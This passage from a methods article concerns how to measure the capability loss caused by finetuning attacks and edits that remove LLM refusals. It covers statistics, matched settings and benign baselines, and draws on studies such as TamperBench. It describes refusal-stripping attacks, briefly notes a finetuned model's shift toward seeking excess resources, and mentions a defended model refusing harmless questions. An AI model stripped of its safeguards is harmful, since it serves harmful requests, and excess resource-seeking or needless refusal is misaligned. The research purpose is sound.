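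When Hossain and colleagues regraded other combinations of model and attack, the language model and the program agreed 98.4% of the time. The language model was more accurate where they differed, but the researchers kept the cheaper program. That is reasonable for their overall results, though high average agreement could hide one badly affected model. On a test of 560 questions, 1.6% disagreement is about nine questions, which could change a model's score by up to 1.6 points if every error went the same way. A simple precaution is to count the replies from each model in which the program found no answer, and to regrade the replies if the tampered model has many more of them.

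Regrading doesn't help when a model fails to address the question. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama-3-8B models from about 40% to about 8%. Random guessing among ten options would give 10%, so a score this low suggests the models often don't choose any of them. The prompts contained a few solved examples, and the CTRL model kept repeating the answer to one of them. The T-Vaccine model usually copied an example word for word, stopped early or answered wrongly.

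Hossain and colleagues then removed the examples, and the scores stayed at 8% and 7%. The CTRL model now repeated single words or lists of options, and the T-Vaccine model refused many harmless questions. The examples had affected how the models failed but hadn't caused the failure.

Whether a formatting failure should count towards the utility cost depends on how the model is used. A missing letter hardly matters to a person reading the replies, but it may break software that acts on them. It is best to report both the strict score and the regraded one.

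### Settings that have to match

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it samples according to its probabilities. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which changing the temperature changes the score. A model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from one-third to 1 across the questions. At temperature 1 it gets two-thirds of them right on average. At temperature 0 it gets three-quarters right, because that is the share of questions where its probability of answering correctly is above one half. A researcher who tested the original model at 0 and the tampered copy at 1 could therefore report a loss of about 8 points even if tampering had not changed any of these probabilities.

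Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they reply, and users can switch this off to save time. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) finetuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share of advice that was subtly harmful, and then tested the model's disposition, such as whether it sought more resources than a task needed. With reasoning on, its answers did not differ detectably from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the share grew.

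Reasoning might similarly mask a loss of skill by letting the model correct a bad first attempt, although Kaplan did not measure capability. Both models should therefore use the same reasoning setting, and testing both with reasoning on and off is better still.

Scores also depend on how long researchers let replies run, because a model that is still reasoning when it reaches the cap scores zero on that question. Young's study of November 2026 allowed 512 tokens on GSM8K and 2,048 on MMLU-Pro, with reasoning off. In the same study, about two-thirds of the edited models' answers to harmful prompts, excluding refusals, stopped at a 512-token cap. If tampering makes a model wordier, a tight cap can lower its math score even when its mathematical ability hasn't changed.

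Solved examples in the prompt can hide damage because they show the model how to format its answer. Young used five examples on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro and none on IFEval and HumanEval. If tampering has made a model worse at producing the expected format, it might score well with five examples and badly with none, so the original and tampered models have to be tested with the same number of examples.

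A benchmark score can also change with number precision, which is the number of bits used to store each weight, and with how strictly answers are graded. Using fewer bits saves memory but rounds the weights. Young's 2025 comparison ran every benchmark at 8 bits and accepted GSM8K answers only in the exact expected form, while the 2026 study used 16 bits and also accepted other forms. The comparison between original and edited models is sound within each study, but taking the original's score from one study and the edited model's from the other would add the effects of rounding and grading to the measured loss.

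It is easy to miss a difference in how the original and tampered models were tested. Young (2026) discloses that two of the study's ten original models were run on a different version of the testing code from their edited copies. For one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, the code also cleaned up the output text differently. Rerunning the original alongside each batch of tampered copies avoids this problem and is safer than reusing an old or published score.

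Researchers should also test the tampered model the way an attacker would use it. Some finetuning attacks produce a model that drops its refusals mainly when a prompt contains certain wording. If a study measures harmfulness with that wording and MMLU-Pro without it, the MMLU-Pro score might overstate how capable the model is when the wording is present. An attacker would probably also leave reasoning on if it improved the answers, so scores with reasoning off may understate the model's capability in an attacker's hands.

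The saved model can differ from the copy a researcher first measured. With one editing method, Young had to rebuild the edit before saving it. The number of refusals per 100 prompts changed by 5 to 9 in the four copies rebuilt on a different type of graphics processor from the one used in the original search, and by at most 2 in the four rebuilt on the same type. Young ran the capability benchmarks on the saved weights, so those scores describe the models that other people would load.

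### A wrong setting that looked like damage

In Young's 2026 study, a single missing line in a configuration file made five edited models look much more altered than they were. The line selects how the software library computes attention, the step that determines how much each earlier token matters to the next one. Gemma-2 models cap the scores in this step, but one of the library's two ways of computing attention ignores the cap. The original Gemma-2-27B configuration file selects the correct way, but the library dropped that line when Young saved the edited copies.

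So in a later check, the limit applied to the original but not to the edited copies. Young noticed this, restored the line and repeated the check on the same weights. The table gives the first-token KL divergence from the original and the number of refusals per 100 harmful prompts.

| Edited copy | KL, wrong setting | KL, correct setting | Refusals, wrong setting | Refusals, correct setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
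| 1 | 0.404 | 0.067 | 89 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.461 | 0.104 | 52 | 74 |
| 3 | 0.491 | 0.081 | 77 | 86 |
| 4 | 0.482 | 0.100 | 23 | 21 |
| 5 | 0.417 | 0.106 | 63 | 72 |

The wrong setting made the divergence four to six times as large. It also made the second copy look much less likely to refuse than it was. Young's benchmark scores were unaffected because they came from different software, which applied the limit to every copy.

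A null test can catch this kind of fault. It compares a model with itself, so any difference comes from the procedure or from chance. Kaplan does this by drawing two independent sets of answers from one model. A more useful test in a tampering study would be to save the unmodified original, reload it and test it by the same steps as the tampered copies. For Gemma-2-27B, that test would probably have shown a large divergence even without an edit.

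### How far chance can move a score

Even with identical settings, a benchmark gives only an estimate of ability, because it contains a small share of the questions its writers could have asked. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply. Let $p$ be the share of that supply that the model would get right. One question then scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$. Its average score is $p$, and its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is

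$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)(0-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and $p$, is the square root of the result:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In about 95% of cases, the measured score is within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Suppose a researcher saves money by testing a model on ten questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and the model gets 80% right. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/570}$, or 1.7 points, so the score is accurate to about ±3.3 points. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 50% is accurate to about ±7 points.

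| Test | Questions | Score | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, full | about 14,000 | 80% | 0.3 | ±0.7 |
| MMLU, ten per subject | 570 | 80% | 1.7 | ±3.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, the subset in TamperBench | 560 | 45% | 2.1 | ±4.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 50% | 1.4 | ±2.7 |
| IFEval | 541 | 80% | 1.7 | ±3.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 50% | 3.6 | ±7.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 80% | 3.1 | ±6.1 |

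These margins are for single scores. If two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{orig}}^2 + \mathrm{SE}_{\text{tamp}}^2}$$

In Young's 2025 comparison, DeepSeek-7B fell from 44.6% to 40.1% on GSM8K under the search tool. By this formula, the loss is 4.5 points with a margin of ±3.8, so the true loss could be between 0.7 and 8.2 points.

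Small tests also produce large gains by chance. In Young's 2026 study, one editing method lowered Qwen2.5-32B's HumanEval score by 4.9 points and raised Olmo-3.1-32B's by 4.9. Each change is a net difference of eight problems out of 164. Anyone who treats the drop as evidence of damage needs a reason not to treat the gain as evidence that removing refusals improves coding.

Comparing many scores makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance. Young's 2025 table contains 27 comparisons with an original model. If none of the edits had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 75% chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level. Holm's procedure, which Young applied to the main tests in 2026, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

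Making fewer comparisons also helps. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that testing every pair among $K$ models takes $K(K-1)/2$ tests, and proposes fitting a single statistical model to all the scores instead. One original and nine tampered copies form 45 pairs, but only the nine that include the original measure a utility cost.

Sampling a model's answers adds to the noise in its score. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing benchmark results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the variance due to sampling. In Miller's example with questions of evenly spread difficulty, using two answers per question instead of one cut the total variance by a third, and using four cut it by half. More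 repeats could cut it by at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes repeated runs give the same or nearly the same results, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature only to reduce noise, because doing so can bias the score or increase the variation between questions.

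### Why ten translations are not ten questions

The standard error formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is not true of MGSM. Its ten translated versions contain 2,500 items but only 250 different problems. A model that fails a problem in German will probably fail it in French too, so the second failure adds little information.

A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating all versions of a problem as one group. For groups of $m$ items whose scores have an average correlation $\rho$ with one another, it is approximately

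$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The 2,500 questions would all be independent if the translations were unrelated ($\rho = 0$), but there would be only 250 independent questions if a model always got all ten versions right or all ten wrong ($\rho = 1$). Using scores from Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points with the simple formula and 1.62 points with clustering. Those two standard errors correspond to a $\rho$ of about 0.28, or roughly 700 independent questions.

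Results for one language avoid this issue because each of the 250 questions is a different problem, but they are imprecise. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is ±5 points, so a 4-point drop in Thai alone is weak evidence that an attack has damaged the model's Thai. Comparing the languages problem by problem, or repeating the test with several tampered copies, would give a more reliable answer.

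### Comparing answers question by question

A tampered model usually gets most of the same questions right as the original, because it has mostly the same knowledge. Comparing only the two averages ignores this. Suppose the original gets 456 of 570 questions right (80%) and the tampered copy gets 444 right (77.9%), as follows:

| | Tampered model right | Tampered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 426 | 30 |
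| Original wrong | 18 | 96 |

The 522 questions on which the models agree contribute nothing to the difference. It comes from the 30 answers that turned wrong and the 18 that turned right, a net loss of 12 questions or 2.1 points. With $b$ answers turning wrong and $c$ turning right, the standard error of the loss is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The paired comparison gives a standard error of 1.2 points here, whereas treating the two scores as independent gives 2.4. Halving the standard error without pairing would take about four times as many questions, while pairing only requires keeping the individual answers.

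McNemar's test uses the same counts to check whether chance alone could explain the loss. If tampering made no difference to accuracy, each of the 48 changed answers would be equally likely to have turned wrong or right. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 18, in either direction, would then occur about 11% of the time, so the loss is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The precision gained by comparing the two models question by question depends on how many answers change. Readers cannot make this comparison if a study publishes only average scores. Miller recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores. The method extends to grouped questions, such as those in MGSM, and also works for finetuning services, since the researcher can save each reply without access to the weights.

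### Showing that a loss is small

The 95% interval for the loss runs from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 4.5 points, so the data are compatible with no damage and also with a loss that many people would care about. The 11% therefore doesn't show that the tampered model has lost nothing.

Less precise tests miss real losses more often. Suppose an attack lowers a model's true accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 5 points, and a fifth of the answers switch between right and wrong. A paired test would find a significant difference only about 35% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" therefore doesn't prove that an attack is harmless to utility, and researchers are most likely to get that result on the smallest and noisiest benchmarks.

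A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof the other way round. Before seeing the results, the researcher sets a margin $\delta$, the largest loss that would still be acceptable. The test starts from the assumption that the loss is at least that large, and rejects this only if the evidence is strong enough. At the 5% level, the requirement is

$$\text{measured loss} + 1.645 \times \mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} < \delta$$

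In the example with 570 questions, the left-hand side is 2.1 + 1.645 × 1.2, or about 4.1 points, so the researcher can claim that the loss is below 5 points but not that it is below 3. If the changes had been split 24 each way, the two scores would have been identical, but the researcher still could not have ruled out a loss of up to 2 points.

Showing that a loss is very small takes many questions. If the same share of answers changed and the true loss were zero, a researcher would need about 5,200 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 1 point. Full MMLU has enough questions, but GSM8K, IFEval and GPQA Diamond would have enough only if far fewer answers changed.

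An equivalence test can show that a score has neither fallen nor risen by more than a set amount. It suits a null test, where a gain would be as suspicious as a loss. For utility cost, the one-sided version, which only rules out a large fall, is usually enough. Kaplan fixes equivalence bounds in advance and, when a test detects no change, reports how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan studies disposition, but a utility study could report the same figure whenever it claims that an attack left capability intact.

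Hossain and colleagues apply the utility bound in TamperBench to the measured score without a margin for error, so it is not a non-inferiority test. For a model that starts at 45% on MMLU-Pro, a relative drop of 10% is 4.5 points. If a fifth of the answers change, the paired standard error on their 560 questions is about 1.9 points. A non-inferiority test would then pass only copies with a measured loss below about 1.4 points.

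### Picking the best of many runs

An attacker can train many copies of a model and keep the best one, so it makes sense for researchers to do the same. But if they report the score they used to choose that copy, it tends to overstate the copy's ability. A measured score depends on both ability and luck, so choosing the highest one favours lucky copies as well as capable ones, and the luck doesn't carry over to new questions.

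Choosing the highest-scoring of many finetuned copies can greatly overstate that copy's accuracy. If 40 copies trained with different settings had the same true accuracy and independent errors with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, the best score would be about 4 points too high on average. In practice, copies of one model tested on the same questions share some of their errors, which reduces the overestimate. A researcher could still conclude that the winning settings preserve capability better than the others, when all 40 preserve it equally well.

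Hossain and colleagues chose among their 40 trials by harmfulness, so this calculation doesn't apply directly to their utility scores. But chance can still affect which copies pass their utility filter. With the 45% model above, a copy that had truly lost 6 points would still pass the 4.5-point limit about one time in five. This matters if the most harmful trials also tend to be the more damaged ones. Their data offer slight evidence of this. Across 48 combinations of model and attack, larger rises in harmfulness tended to go with larger MMLU-Pro losses, though the rank correlation was weak (−0.39). The chosen copy's measured harmfulness is also probably too high, because it is the maximum of many noisy scores.

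The remedy is to choose the copy on one set of questions and report its scores on another. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so using 560 for the selection leaves more than 11,000, and only the chosen copy needs to be tested on those.

Young's 2026 study shows how scores can change after selection. Young considered only edited copies within a limit on KL divergence, chose among them by their refusals on 100 development prompts, and then tested the chosen models on 972 different harmful prompts. The method with the fewest refusals on the development prompts also had the fewest on the new prompts in only seven of 12 sets of runs. Young did not use the five capability benchmarks to choose models, so this selection did not bias the measurements of lost capability.

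### Variation between training runs

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so changing it produces a different model from the same data and settings. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) finetuned two small models on harmless instruction data, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each finetuned model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed moved the share from 73% to 82%.

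Fraser and colleagues also tested the same copies repeatedly at temperature 0.7. The finetuned models' scores generally varied more than the originals', so a null test on the original alone may underestimate the noise in a tampered copy's score. When Young repeated ten searches for edited models with a second seed, the share of harmful prompts the models refused changed by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2.

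These figures describe harmfulness and refusal, and accuracy on harmless tasks may vary less. A study can measure that variation by training several copies with different seeds. If the copies' true accuracies have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the average utility cost over $R$ copies is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 2 points and the paired standard error is 1.2. One copy gives a standard error of 2.3 points, and five copies give 1.5. Adding questions shrinks only the second term, so with a single copy the standard error stays above 2 points even on an unlimited benchmark. (The formula treats the error from the choice of questions as common to all copies, which is slightly pessimistic.)

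Variation between runs of the same attack matters to a researcher who wants to know how much the attack typically lowers a score, but an auditor assessing one particular tampered model found online can ignore it. The 18.8-point loss on GSM8K that Young reports is far too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but it comes from a single edited copy of Yi-1.5-9B, and another run of the same tool might have produced a much smaller loss.

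## How can damage from the attack be told apart from ordinary finetuning damage?

A drop that remains after these checks is a real loss of utility, but the harmful content of the training data may not have caused it. Ordinary finetuning can do similar damage, as it did at Thomson Reuters. To measure how much of the loss is specific to the attack, a researcher has to compare the attacked model with a baseline finetuned on benign data as well as with the original model.

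### Why any finetuning can cost capability

A model that has learned one task often gets worse at it when trained on another, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), it is almost impossible in practice to teach a language model to follow instructions without it losing any of its general skills. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) predicts forgetting even with small datasets and short training runs, and many finetuning attacks use both.

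Forgetting happens because a model's abilities share the same weights. Let $L$ be the model's average error on the tasks it could already do. The developer has trained the original model until small changes to the weights barely affect $L$, so if finetuning changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the error rises by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta$$

The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the error rises when the weights move in each direction. Doubling the change in the weights quadruples the damage, and some changes do far more damage than others of the same size. This approximation holds only for modest changes, but it explains elastic weight consolidation, one of the remedies that *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) tested. Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty of this form to the training objective, which ordinary finetuning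 lacks, to discourage changes to the weights that an earlier task relied on.

Narrow training data can badly damage a model's general capability, because every example pushes the model towards the same kind of answer. In *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026), training on synthetic school mathematics raised accuracy on those problems from 14–23% to 93–97% in models of three sizes, but lowered their general scores by 7.5 to 8.2 points. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a much larger loss in general capability, averaging 33.2 points. Its finetuned model improved from 40.6% to 65.0% correct on mathematics but stopped following the problems' format instructions.

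Other finetuning runs do little harm. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to write programs in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. The model lost 2.6 points on MMLU, 1.5 on GSM8K and 0.6 on HumanEval. The GSM8K and HumanEval losses are only three problems out of 200 and one out of 164, so only the MMLU loss is clearly larger than chance would produce. Ordinary damage ranges from almost nothing to 33 points, so a 5-point drop in an attacked model is impossible to interpret on its own.

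The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, has a large effect on how much a model forgets. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, 2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and averaged results over three seeds. The setting that scored best on tool use caused severe forgetting. A lower learning rate with smaller batches (fewer examples per step) scored 1.03 points worse on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. Smaller batches help because they give the model more steps on the same data, so it can still learn the task when each step is small.

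A low learning rate does not always limit the damage, though. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without instruction training, on worked reasoning. After one pass through the data, its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher learning rate and to 40.5% at a rate five times lower. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 61.8% to 69.3% at the higher rate but fell to 58.6% at the lower one. A second pass at the lower rate raised MMLU-Pro to 69.4%, but IFEval only reached 41.6%. The lower rate may have left the model halfway through learning a new way of answering, which would explain the recovery on MMLU-Pro but not the lasting loss on IFEval.

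These results make it hard to guess the ordinary damage in advance. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) concludes that the training method alone doesn't predict how much a model will forget, and that researchers have to measure it before and after finetuning.

### Comparing three models

The design uses the original model, a benign-finetuning baseline and the attacked model, and the researcher runs the same benchmark on all of them. If $O$, $B$ and $A$ are their scores, then

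$$\underbrace{A - O}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{(B - O)}_{\text{ordinary damage}} + \underbrace{(A - B)}_{\text{the attack's own part}}$$

Suppose the original model scores 80%, the harmlessly finetuned copy 77% and the attacked copy 76%. Of the attacked copy's 4-point loss, harmless finetuning accounts for 3 points and the attack for 1.

The total loss of utility matters to an attacker, or to a developer judging the risk of a release, whatever caused it. The part caused by the attack itself matters to anyone studying why the model got worse, such as a researcher asking whether removing refusals inherently damages reasoning, and to a finetuning provider comparing attackers with ordinary customers. Subtracting the ordinary finetuning damage and reporting only the remainder as "the utility cost" would understate how much the attack degrades the model.

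Without a copy of the model finetuned on benign data, we can only guess whether the attack itself caused the damage. In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 mini lost accuracy on MMLU under every kind of finetuning compared. That pattern suggests ordinary finetuning damage, but every kind compared was an attack, so the results can't show whether benign finetuning would have done the same.

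Each difference includes the uncertainty of both scores. The table gives the margins of error for the example on a 570-question test and on the full MMLU, assuming the scores' errors are independent.

| Comparison | Change (points) | 95% margin, 570 questions | 95% margin, 14,042 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (attacked − original) | −4 | ±4.8 | ±1.0 |
| Ordinary damage (benign − original) | −3 | ±4.8 | ±1.0 |
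| Attack's own part (attacked − benign) | −1 | ±4.9 | ±1.0 |

On the small test, even the total loss could be due to chance. On the full MMLU, the total loss and the ordinary finetuning damage are clearly distinguishable from chance, but the damage from the attack itself is borderline. Comparing the two finetuned copies question by question would reduce the uncertainty. If exactly one copy were correct on 8% of the questions, the margin on the last row would shrink to ±0.5.

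Those margins leave out the variation between training runs. If the true accuracy of copies trained with different seeds has a standard deviation of 1 point, then comparing one benign copy with one attacked copy gives a margin of ±2.8 points on the loss caused by the attack itself, even with the paired comparison. Reducing that margin to ±1 point takes about ten copies of each. A researcher who can't train that many can still report the total loss with some confidence, without attributing it to the attack or to ordinary finetuning.

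An error in the benign copy's score also affects both parts of the loss. If chance lowers that score by 1 point, the ordinary damage looks 1 point larger and the attack's own part looks 1 point smaller, while the total stays the same. It is therefore better to give both parts in points, with margins of error, than to report that "75% of the loss is ordinary damage". In the example, that percentage could easily be 50 or 100.

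### What has to match

Because $B$ cancels out, the equation holds for any value of $B$, even one from a poor baseline. The attack's own part is meaningful only if the benign copy differs from the attacked one in the content of its training data and in nothing else that affects capability.

- The model, its version and the provider. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that, at a fixed learning rate, finetuning changed a model's predictions on general text more the longer its pretraining had been. A baseline from a similar model, or an earlier version of the same one, may therefore show the wrong amount of damage. A commercial provider may also choose some settings itself, so it is safest to run both jobs on the same service at about the same time.
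- The number of examples, epochs and steps. An epoch is one pass through the data, and the number of steps is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. Matching only the steps isn't enough. A thousand examples seen three times give as many steps as 3,000 seen once, but more repetition. Sheikh's two copies, which differed in just this way, solved equally many problems at first and then reacted very differently to further training.
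- The learning rate and batch size. Joshi and colleagues' results show that these can change the loss by 9 points with the training data held constant.
- The length and format of the answers. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless examples grouped by answer length, and the shortest answers produced noticeably lower MT-Bench scores. If the harmful answers are paragraphs and the benign ones are single words, the comparison mixes the effect of harmful content with the effect of brevity.
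- The finetuning method. A light method such as LoRA does not always forget less. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), LoRA and full finetuning each taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the answers to 168 new MMLU questions. The fully finetuned copy forgot 188 that the model had known, and the LoRA copy 176. On medical questions LoRA forgot slightly more, 286 against 264.

Some attacks mix harmful examples into a larger harmless dataset. The cleanest control keeps the harmless examples and replaces only the harmful ones with harmless text of similar length and style. Training the control on a different dataset would change nearly all the data.

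TamperBench meets most of these conditions. Hossain and colleagues used 1,350 examples for both harmful and benign finetuning and searched the same range of settings for each. However, the two datasets differ in more than harmfulness, since the benign data is text from novels (BookCorpus) and the harmful data is requests and answers. A bigger obstacle to comparing utility losses is that they chose the most harmful copy within the utility bound for both benign and harmful runs. The bound excludes copies with large losses from both groups, and the chosen copies may have had quite different learning rates and numbers of steps. This method suits finding the worst case within a bound, but it leaves the cause of any utility loss unclear.

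The benign copy can reasonably be finetuned with either the attack's settings or the settings a customer would choose, and the two comparisons can give different answers. Using the attack's settings for both copies isolates the effect of the data, so it tests whether the attack's data caused the damage. But those settings may work poorly for the harmless task and produce a model no customer would keep. Testing whether an attacker's model is as capable as a customer's therefore requires finetuning the benign copy with a customer's settings.

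*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins et al., 2026) argues for choosing finetuning settings by a capability goal. The researchers finetuned four small models on five harmless datasets, with four LoRA configurations each, and tested the copies after each of five epochs. Four of the datasets had answers that a program could check, so the researchers could pick the copy that had learned its task best, as a practitioner would, and this was generally the one from the last epoch. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell, so a study that stopped after one epoch could have reported a side effect that most users would never see. The researchers did not track general benchmarks such as MMLU in this way, but the same reasoning applies to a utility baseline.

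### How a poor baseline misleads

The choice of baseline can make an attack look less damaging than it is. Training on benign data that is badly written or full of mistakes will damage the model more than training on well-written data would. In the earlier example, suppose a poor dataset brings the benign copy down to 74% instead of 77%. The ordinary damage becomes 6 points, and the attack appears to have improved the model by 2 points.

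Guan and colleagues' results show how much can depend on the benign dataset. Llama-2-7B-Chat's MT-Bench score, averaged over three runs, fell from 5.40 to 3.62 after finetuning on harmful data, a total loss of 1.78. They also finetuned the model on harmless data from Alpaca and Dolly, two instruction datasets, using either 100 random examples or the full set. The study didn't divide the loss into attack damage and ordinary finetuning damage, but the split can be calculated from its scores.

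| Benign baseline | Its score | Ordinary damage | Attack's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 3.61 | −1.79 | +0.01 |
| 100 random Dolly examples | 2.91 | −2.49 | +0.71 |
| All of Alpaca | 3.92 | −1.48 | −0.30 |
| All of Dolly | 3.36 | −2.04 | +0.26 |

Ordinary finetuning explains the whole loss when the baseline is random Alpaca examples. When it is random Dolly examples, harmful data appears to damage the model less than harmless data does. When it is all of Alpaca, the attack did some damage beyond that of ordinary finetuning. Judging by the variation between runs, only the +0.71 difference is too large to attribute to chance, with a standard error of about 0.17. The full datasets are also poor matches because they contain far more examples. Under all four baselines, most of the loss, at least 1.48 of the 1.78 points, also occurs with harmless data.

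The opposite error occurs when the benign data resembles the benchmark. Finetuning then raises the benign copy's score, which makes the attack look more damaging than it was. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, finetuning Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K's training problems raised its GSM8K accuracy from 45.9% to 68.5%. Suppose an attacked copy of the same model scored 44%. It would be about 2 points below the original but more than 24 points below the copy trained on GSM8K, and almost all of that larger gap would come from the benign copy's improvement. A dataset can also raise scores in less obvious ways, for instance by training the model to answer with a single letter before a multiple-choice test.

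A researcher can catch a misleading baseline by testing the benign copy on both the benchmark and the task it was finetuned on. Improvement on the benchmark suggests that the training data overlaps with it. If the copy got worse at everything, including its own task, that suggests bad data or bad training settings.

It is safer still to use at least two benign datasets from different sources, each similar to the attack data in length and format, to check whether the result depends on the choice of dataset. If the change attributed to the attack itself is −1 point with one dataset and −1.5 with the other, the conclusion is fairly solid. If it changes sign, as in the table, the study can only draw a conclusion about the total change. A study should report the two results separately, because averaging them would hide the disagreement.

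Each dataset also needs several seeds, because a benign copy that happens to score unusually well would distort every comparison that uses it. Five seeds each for the attack dataset and two benign datasets make 15 training jobs. Murphy and colleagues paid about $50 per job on commercial services in 2025, so the training would cost about $750, not including the benchmarks.

### A control that changed the explanation

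TamperBench used a benign control to rule out the obvious explanation for the collapse of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score under the CTRL defence, which was that CTRL's rewriting of the training answers had ruined the model. CTRL has a language model rewrite these answers into more predictable text before finetuning, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. The same reasoning applies to damage from attacks.

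Hossain and colleagues checked this by finetuning the same model on the same mixture of datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and BeaverTails) without the rewriting. When the prompt contained solved examples, this plain copy failed in the same way as the CTRL copy. Without solved examples, it scored 3%, compared with 8% for the CTRL copy. The rewriting was therefore not needed to explain the collapse. They suggest that the training settings or the data sources may need adjusting. They had already cut the number of epochs from 50 to 5 because the longer run caused catastrophic forgetting.

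The control doesn't prove that the rewriting is harmless. Both scores are below the 10% expected from guessing, so the test can't show further damage, and the gap between 3% and 8% is not evidence that CTRL protects the model. A milder run, in which the plain copy kept most of its ability, would better test whether rewriting adds any damage. The rewriting did affect the CTRL copy's answers, about a fifth of which contained phrases from the rewriting instructions, such as "Rewritten response".

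### Why the benign copy is not a control for safety

Harmless finetuning can weaken a model's refusals as well as its capability, so using the benign copy as the baseline for harmfulness would understate the attack's effect. The safety comparison should therefore use the original model, even when the utility comparison uses the benign copy.

Finetuning on harmless data can make a model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), finetuning a Llama 3 model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled, to 75.4%. Two versions with additional safety training started at 0% and rose to 85.7% and 59.6%. Their scores on a science test and a test of news knowledge fell much less. Hossain and colleagues found a more moderate increase. The average StrongREJECT score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was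 0.35 after benign finetuning and 0.85 after malicious finetuning. They had picked the most harmful of the benignly finetuned copies within the utility bound, so a typical customer's model would probably score lower than 0.35.

Alssum and colleagues treat the loss of refusals as another case of catastrophic forgetting, with safety as the earlier task. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks the weights during harmless training, instead of only comparing them before and after, and finds that small updates accumulated in directions associated with harmful answers. This would explain why the overall size of the weight change poorly predicts the loss of safety.

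In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) measured both kinds of loss in three models that take spoken questions. They finetuned the models on harmless spoken questions and answers, and tested reasoning with part of Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks.

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled, before | After | Change in reasoning score (points) |
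|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 65.58% | −5.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 24.42% | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 30.09% | +0.7 |

Roh and colleagues describe the changes in reasoning as slight and conclude that finetuning damaged safety specifically, rather than the model as a whole. The results for Qwen2.5-Omni support this, since the model began to fulfil almost a third of the harmful requests with no measurable loss on the benchmark.

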